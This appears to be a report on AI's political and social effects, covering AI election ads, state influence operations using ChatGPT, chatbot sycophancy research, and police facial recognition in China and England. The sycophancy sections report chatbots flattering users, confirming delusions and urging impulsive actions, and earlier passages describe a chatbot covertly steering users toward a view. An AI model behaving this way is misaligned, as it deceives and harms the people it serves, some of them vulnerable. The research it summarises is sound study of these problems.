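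These figures all measure spending and use, not votes changed. They are also hard to interpret as a measure of deception. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified ads through disclaimers, news reports, and staff who flagged videos that seemed to contain AI material. It counts an ad whether AI was used for a stock shot of a handshake or to make an opponent appear to say something they never said. The group calls its total an undercount, because AI often leaves no visible trace and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Some of the growth since 2024 may also come from researchers and journalists looking harder, although that can hardly explain a 3,000-fold increase.

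The money traced to AI ads paid for showing them, and without AI the same campaigns would probably have spent much of it on showing conventional ads. The effect of AI is therefore the difference between the effects of the two kinds of ad. The sums are also modest by the standards of American elections. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to October 11, more than three times what the group had traced to AI ads all year.

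Some of the ads were plainly deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. A fabricated speech that viewers take for real is manipulation, even if it changes few votes. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that such videos may influence even people who recognise them as AI, and may lead others to stop believing anything. He offered these as warnings and did not measure either effect.

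The closest measurements come from survey experiments, mostly with text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads. In another set of experiments, summarised by PsyPost, a six-minute chat moved support for American presidential candidates by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale. These studies concern chatbots that argue with people, whereas campaigns spent the $187 million on ads. The only obvious advantages of an AI-generated video over a filmed one are that it is cheaper and can show things that never happened.

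Disclosure might also do less than its supporters hope. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most readers believed the label. That result may not extend to deepfakes, because a sound argument for paying student athletes remains sound if an AI wrote it, but a video of a candidate's speech is worthless as evidence once viewers know that the speech never took place. The experiment did not test labels on anything like the Talarico ad, where a label would have given viewers information they needed.

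### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Foreign governments and their contractors cannot openly buy airtime, so they have to work harder to reach an audience. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. Each reached more people than nearly all the campaigns OpenAI had previously exposed.

The Russian operators appear to have controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented director called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but they also meddled in Argentine and Bolivian politics. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre hired local staff who wrote much of its published material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake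 leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings, but OpenAI found that they mostly used it to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of the pieces, so the articles could have reached many people. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but this purely automated part of the campaign mostly failed, as the comments attracted few likes or replies.

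OpenAI rated the campaigns' reach itself, on a scale from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a campaign scores 1 if it stays within one community on one platform, and 6 if it triggers a policy response or concrete action such as violence. None of the first five operations OpenAI disrupted scored above 2. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5.

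Some of the evidence for the Russian score comes from outside the company. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it. In Ecuador, fact-checkers had already responded to a false video about recruitment for the war in Ukraine. These reactions are better evidence than the operators' own reports, because the operators had reason to exaggerate to their bosses. The reactions show that the stories spread widely enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed them or whether anyone voted differently.

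It is also unclear how much of the reach was due to AI. OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Using a front organisation with unwitting staff is an old technique, and these campaigns got their credibility from the staff and the real news outlets. Nimmo's 2024 point about distribution still applies, except that the operators had now found a way to distribute their material.

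### Close races and undetected campaigns

Small effects can still decide elections, and Velez and colleagues concede this about their own result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a country's 40 million voters use a chatbot whose owner covertly favours one of two candidates, and that half of those users do not already support that candidate. If the 1-point shift carried over to them, the candidate would gain

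40 million × 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 60,000 votes.

Each vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the margin would move by 120,000 votes, or 0.3% of the total. Most national elections have larger margins, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The upper end of the interval, 3.7 points, would make the shift almost four times as large. Polls would not reveal either shift, because a typical poll has a sampling error of about 3 points.

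This is a good argument against complacency, but it supports a much narrower prediction than mass manipulation. In a race that close, a television ad or bad weather could also have made the difference. The 1-point figure may be too high for a real election, because people hold firmer views about well-known candidates than about basic income. On the other hand, a determined company could do more than give its model a short instruction. It could train the model to persuade, or steer its web searches towards friendly sources, neither of which the experiment tested.

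The sceptics' case is weaker for campaigns that nobody has caught. OpenAI can only investigate people who use its products, and the Russian and Iranian operators left their internal reports on its servers. More careful operators could run a freely available model on their own computers, where no AI company would see them. The rise in OpenAI's scores from 2 to 5 could mean campaigns have become more effective, or that investigators have become better at finding the effective ones.

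Campaigns that spread stories in public are hard to keep secret, because anything that reaches millions of people also reaches journalists. Private conversations with a chatbot are easier to hide, but outsiders can test for a hidden instruction by repeatedly sending the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers begin to lean one way. In the experiment, the covert chatbot brought up basic income in 11% of the conversations in which a user had given it an opening, so an auditor who held 100 such conversations would expect about 11 mentions. The auditor would also have to pose as users with different political views, because this chatbot argued for basic income with users who opposed it and against it with users who supported it, and an average over both groups could look balanced.

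## Chatbots that flatter their users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Unlike covert persuasion, it can develop without an operator who has a hidden aim. It affects people who came for help with a quarrel or a crisis and may not realise that a different answer was possible.

### How ratings reward agreement

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. In a third stage, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

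probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this training can amplify a bias in the ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good critical one 55% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by e^(0.2 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 7.4. The raters' slight preference would raise a chatbot's rate of agreement from 50% to 88%, even if no rater wanted flattery.

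Human raters tend to prefer the more agreeable answer, though sometimes only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were common. Much of this preference is reasonable, since a good adviser agrees with people who are right, but it is worrying when the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about morals and relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote for the answer they like. For the same kind of claim in a dataset designed to study diverse values across five countries, the gap was −2.3 points, meaning that raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

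Human ratings probably don't fully explain chatbots' sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Across nine comparisons, the models were on average about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. That stage raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The paper concludes that most of the sycophancy came from the original training text and the example answers. However, developers often use existing chatbots to write example answers, so these could reflect earlier raters' preferences. The result also may not apply to a company that trains on its own customers' votes, as OpenAI did in 2025.

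### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

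The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the theory well, but the company did not publish separate tests of each change, so how much the buttons contributed is unknown.

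OpenAI's safety checks also failed to catch the problem. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company trusted a trial with a small group of users, which had gone well. That trial measured whether people liked the model, so it missed sycophancy for the same reason the training did.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when user trials look good. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a slower reasoning model that applied safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). An October update to GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 92% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the August version. On conversations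 about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI wrote and scored these tests itself, and clinicians who judged the model's answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

Newer models have not become steadily less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so Gemini 3.0 scored about the same as 2.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 on the company's own scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The two scales are not comparable.

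Memory features could make this flattery worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study of how sycophancy affects people. It first compared 11 models with human advisers on 11,587 descriptions of personal situations. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the difference of 48 reported for ordinary requests for advice is measured from a human rate of 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

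Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict from one of those Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

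| Experiment | People | Rise in feeling "in the right" (points) | Fall in willingness to repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.07 (62%) | 1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 (43%) | 1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 (25%) | 0.49 (10%) |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people already hold firm views about their own quarrels. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of people who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other participants. Those who received sycophantic advice also rated it as better and were 13% more willing to ask for advice again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their chatbots sycophantic.

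These percentages compare an approving chatbot with a critical one, not with using no chatbot, so some of the gap may exist because the critical chatbot made people *more* willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that did include one, with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This experiment measured different outcomes from the earlier study, so it is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters a lot.

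*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the common fear that flattering chatbots entrench people's views. In the study, 1,500 people faced economic and social decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, while others decided alone. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Only 10% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted that people would move closer together. Flattering advice can contain useful information, and people may discount the flattery once they are used to it.

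When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more sycophantic, the convergence weakened, but people still did not end up further apart than those who had decided alone. Users also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may not profit from unlimited flattery. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary chatbot, with no upward trend over time. However, an investment task is very different from a quarrel with a sister, and neither experiment involved people with delusions.

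Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic does not seem to protect them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they felt just as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

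This makes it harder to say whether sycophancy is manipulation. Under the test in the first section, it is manipulation only if people would object to it once they saw it, and many seem not to. In the study that made the neutral comparison, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one over a neutral and a challenging one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Nobody had told them that it would agree with almost anything, so their choice is weak evidence of informed consent.

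### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

The longer-term prediction is that people will come to depend on chatbots and withdraw from each other. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

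The differences were tiny. With equal use, people who used the expressive voice ended 0.03 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones, but slightly less dependent. Loneliness and time with other people both fell a little over the four weeks, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

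The most widely repeated finding was that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Lonely people may use chatbots more, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. The typical participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for under 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. The study also did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was.

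Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues varied how sycophantic a chatbot was in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of a neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but they were almost as inclined to take their problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, and felt almost as well understood by it. Three weeks may be too short for lower satisfaction to reduce social contact, and none of these studies can rule out that it does so over years.

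### What usage data can and cannot show

Experiments with volunteers cannot measure rare disasters, so researchers have also searched real conversations. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the numbers are large:

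800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning

800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania

Many of these could be false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. As a made-up example, suppose 800,000 users really were planning suicide and the detection software caught 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, or about 560,000 people, the total would again be 1.2 million, and nearly half of them would not have been at risk.

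Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. That requires the rate among similar people who do not use a chatbot:

excess cases = 800 million × (rate among users − rate among similar non-users)

If the second rate were also 0.15%, the excess would be zero. If it were 0.10%, there would be 400,000 extra cases a week, and if it were 0.20%, chatbots would be preventing 400,000. OpenAI's figures are compatible with all three. Nobody knows the second rate, because people who don't use a chatbot leave no transcripts, and people in despair may be especially likely to use one. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a flattering chatbot. The withdrawn GPT-4o update might serve as a natural experiment if OpenAI compared signs of crisis before, during and after the few days it was live, but that is a short time in which to detect a rare outcome.

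For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. In 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. This potential came more often from Claude validating what the user already believed than from Claude inventing falsehoods. In some conversations, Claude answered claims of persecution or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED".

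Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They regard this as a lower bound, since people rarely come back to report what they did next. Some of these users would have held the same beliefs without Claude, so the figure doesn't measure how many delusions Claude caused. The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some form of distortion, including letting Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its model on thumbs-up votes, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would therefore reward some of the conversations it most needed to prevent.

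### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Families and users are suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to take her own life (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (*Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, Law360). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco on October 16, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

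A trial could establish facts that usage data cannot. The transcripts would show what the chatbot wrote and when, and the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal documents about what it knew of the risk. The court would then decide whether the company had been careless and whether that carelessness contributed to one person's death. The second question also requires judging what would have happened otherwise, but lawyers can argue it from the details of that person's life, and a civil court only has to find the link more likely than not.

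Several court victories for the families would not show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, because some people who confide in ChatGPT would have died by suicide without it. The lawsuits could also succeed even if chatbots reduce suicides overall, since a product can help many people and still be responsible for one person's death. If OpenAI settles, the court may make no finding, and the internal documents may stay private.

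## Facial recognition and protest in Chinese cities

Street cameras are much harder to avoid than chatbots. Researchers have studied the political effects of these cameras most closely in China, because its government treats protest as a threat and its police buy a lot of facial recognition software. The software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database.

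### Why cheap identification should help autocrats

Arresting everyone near a demonstration is expensive and makes new enemies, so an autocrat who wants to stop protests needs to know whom to target. AI makes it easier to identify who was in a crowd and to predict who might join the next one. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) adds that a government can use such predictions to aim punishments and rewards at particular people. Facial recognition can also prevent a protest without any arrests if people stay at home because they expect the police to recognise them.

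Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that city-wide face recognition and similar systems already strengthen authoritarian power, partly because these systems make decisions with no human involved.

One reason for doubt is that police have to connect the systems and use them competently. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of some 76,000 Chinese procurement notices, found that coordination was partial at best and effectiveness uncertain. Another is that economists have long argued that autocracies are bad at innovation, because entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize what they build. Beraja and colleagues think facial recognition may be an exception, because its developers need huge amounts of data and the police have it. A firm that gets access through a police contract can use what it learns to build products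 for shops and banks. Political control and innovation would then strengthen each other, which they call "AI-tocracy".

### What the police bought after unrest

To test this, Beraja and colleagues combined three datasets. The first was 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database of news reports. These included protests, public demands and threats, for example of a boycott. For the second, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The third was the firms' official software registrations.

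The researchers tracked each prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's summary statistics, this means roughly 18 more episodes of unrest were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts. The quarterly averages were 2.4 episodes and 1.7 contracts.

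Police purchases of facial recognition software were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, which suggests that the police were responding to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits went into desk jobs. These hiring changes suggest that departments didn't buy the software only to impress their superiors.

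To guard against a common cause of unrest and purchases, such as fast economic growth, Beraja and colleagues used weather as an instrumental variable, as in the first section's rain example. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the algorithm splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24. That is close to the simpler estimate of 0.20, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but the higher estimates deserve little weight.

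### Whether the software reduced unrest

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the software where unrest has already occurred. The best-equipped prefectures could therefore have the most unrest even if the software is very effective.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how much unrest rose in different prefectures when conditions were equally favourable to it. They first used unrest elsewhere and the weather, which the police can't control, to score how favourable conditions were for unrest in each prefecture and quarter. Then they added up the facial recognition contracts that the local police had signed by the end of the previous quarter. If the software works, favourable conditions should increase unrest less where the police already have more of the software.

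In the main version of the test, the result was

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S,

where S is the police's stock of facial recognition, in standard deviations above the average. In a prefecture with an average stock (S = 0), a rise of one standard deviation in the weather score raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 episodes. With a stock one standard deviation higher (S = 1), the same weather raises it by 0.69, or about 13 episodes. The extra software has cut the effect of the weather by a quarter.

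| What the prefecture has more of | Effect of favourable weather at the average level | Change for one standard deviation more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | −0.23 | 25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 | 62% |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 | 5% (could be chance) |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 | 1% (could be chance) |

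Beraja and colleagues say that software and cameras together halved the effect, but their coefficients imply a 62% reduction. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which makes sense if the police can film a crowd but don't have enough staff to identify the people in it.

The third row of the table is a placebo test for the possibility that prefectures with good local government both adopt new technology and have fewer protests. If that explained the result, AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should also appear to weaken the effect of the weather on protests, but it had no clear effect. The fourth row tests whether an earlier protest leads to a general crackdown that prevents the next one. This explanation also looks unlikely, because past unrest made almost no difference to how a prefecture reacted to the weather.

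### How firm the result is

The evidence that facial recognition suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. Beraja and colleagues ran four versions of the main test, each with different economic controls. Two reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and two reached only 10%. In the version behind the formula above, the 95% confidence interval runs from practically no reduction to a reduction of about half. The placebo test is not decisive either, because the estimates for police AI and other AI differ by only about 1.5 standard errors if they are independent, and chance could explain a gap of that size.

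A police force that buys a lot of facial recognition may also have better informants or send more officers onto the streets. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the result, but hiring does not measure how a force uses its officers. These other differences matter because the score relies heavily on combining weather with unrest elsewhere, as weather alone hardly predicts unrest in China. When there are protests in other cities, a well-prepared force would probably be on alert with or without the software.

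The study supports the claim that facial recognition dampens surges of unrest, but it doesn't show how much unrest the software prevented overall. In the same model, one standard deviation more police software is associated with 0.008 standard deviations less unrest in average weather, or about 0.15 fewer episodes per quarter. Software combined with cameras is associated with more unrest in average weather. Both results probably make the technology look less effective than it is, since police buy it where they expect unrest.

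The results could also reflect censorship, because the unrest figures come from news reports. If the prefectures with the most software were also the best at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show a fall in unrest even if there were just as many protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. They also found similar results when they analysed protests, demands and threats separately, even though these differ in sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

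The data also don't show how the software reduces unrest. In Dizikes (2023), *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja suggests that it is "effective in chilling unrest", which implies people stay at home out of fear. The police may instead have used it to find and detain organisers, and the study has no arrest records that could distinguish between these explanations.

Beraja and colleagues claim that AI contributes to the Chinese state's power to coerce people, but they deny that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

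### The protests of November 2022

The data on unrest end in 2020, two years before the best-known protests against the Chinese government in decades. In November 2022, ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, and many Chinese people blamed pandemic restrictions for slowing the escape and rescue. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, some of the most heavily monitored in the world. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign.

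The protests show that mass protest is possible under heavy surveillance, which is compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. If software cuts the effect of favourable conditions by a quarter, most of the effect remains, and a big enough grievance can still bring out large crowds. Their estimate also mostly reflects unrest that a change in the weather could start or prevent, whereas people who have spent months under lockdown may protest regardless of the weather or the risk.

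Surveillance may have mattered more afterwards. Journalists reported that the police used phone data and facial recognition to trace people who had taken part. The protests soon ended, but the government also dropped most of its pandemic restrictions in early December, which removed the main reason to protest. Either the police tracing or the policy change could explain why the crowds did not return.

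### Gains for firms and sales abroad

AI-tocracy also argues that political control helps the technology industry. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter, and treated these contracts as politically motivated. Over the next two years, the firms produced about ten more software products, a rise of 49%. Around five were for commercial customers.

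Winning any government contract might help a firm, so the researchers also compared the police contractors with firms whose first contract, in a prefecture with similar unrest, came from a body other than the police. The police contractors still produced between four and ten more products, depending on the controls, though one of the six estimates could be due to chance. Firms without contracts did not produce less, so the contractors' gains apparently did not displace other firms' work. Product counts are a poor measure of quality, but the results suggest that police demand pays for software that people then use elsewhere.

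Police contractors were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the US with 215.

China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for its exports of other advanced technology. The United States showed no such bias. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a surveillance AI deal with China in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest.

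The autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also tended to see their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from governments seeking more control, and they reject the conclusion that the cameras damaged democracy. They found that imports of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest. A similar but less certain decline accompanied purchases of American surveillance AI.

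One of the 21 countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. Data on the deals also don't show how buyers used the technology or whether it worked.

### Newer systems since 2020

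Chinese police and censors now have much more capable models than the ones in these data, including language models that can read messages and describe images. Research on these newer systems mostly documents what the authorities buy and plan.

For the Australian Strategic Policy Institute report *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined procurement papers, company filings and job advertisements. They found that AI now does much of China's online censorship, and can flag and delete banned material within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement, which seems to conflict with the claim by Barez and colleagues that no human is involved. The government is also developing models to monitor communications in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because most commercial models handle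 these languages poorly.

Ryan and colleagues also tested Chinese models on 200 images that were likely to trigger censorship. They found censorship at several layers of the systems, but such a test cannot show how censorship changes what people believe or whether they protest. The report concludes that AI makes the police, prosecutors and prisons more efficient. That is plausible, but contracts and job advertisements are not enough to measure it.

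*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, examined more than 300,000 procurement records on surveillance in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. According to China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026), authorities want to combine street cameras, satellites, noise sensors and social media posts to predict unrest. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mei (2026) sees such platforms as a way for leaders to work around a fragmented security bureaucracy without reforming it, and warns that they may create new vulnerabilities. If local agencies still don't cooperate, buying better software may achieve less than the procurement records suggest.

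Chinese officials and companies have their own reasons to exaggerate. At a police equipment fair in Beijing, manufacturers advertised cameras that supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation" (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article from the state-run magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and cites a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025, but the fall may have had other causes.

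Hong Kong may eventually provide a better comparison. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network on November 16, 2026, and said the network's purposes include safeguarding national security. They promised to have officers review anything the system flags and to delete personal data within six months. The precise starting date makes it easier to compare behaviour before and after, but large protests had already almost disappeared after Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, so even a very effective system would have few left to prevent.

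## Live facial recognition by English police

The studies of Chinese cities measured what the police bought and how much unrest followed, but not how often the software misidentified people. English forces have published more about accuracy. Essex Police commissioned two outside tests of its system and publishes the results of its deployments.

### How a face becomes an alert

Before each deployment, officers draw up a watchlist of people they want to find, such as suspects, people who have broken court orders, and missing children. Cameras mounted on a marked van or a lamppost film a public street. For every face in the video, the software finds the most similar image on the watchlist and scores their similarity. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the force, an operator gets an alert and compares the two images by eye. Officers in the street then decide whether to stop the person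 and check who they are. If the score is below the threshold, the software deletes the face data in under a second, according to Essex Police.

Essex Police uses a match threshold of 55 on a scale from 1 to 100. This does not mean a 55% chance that the match is correct, and the same number means something different in another company's software. Essex Police once justified a threshold with test results for a rival product, as campaigners pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

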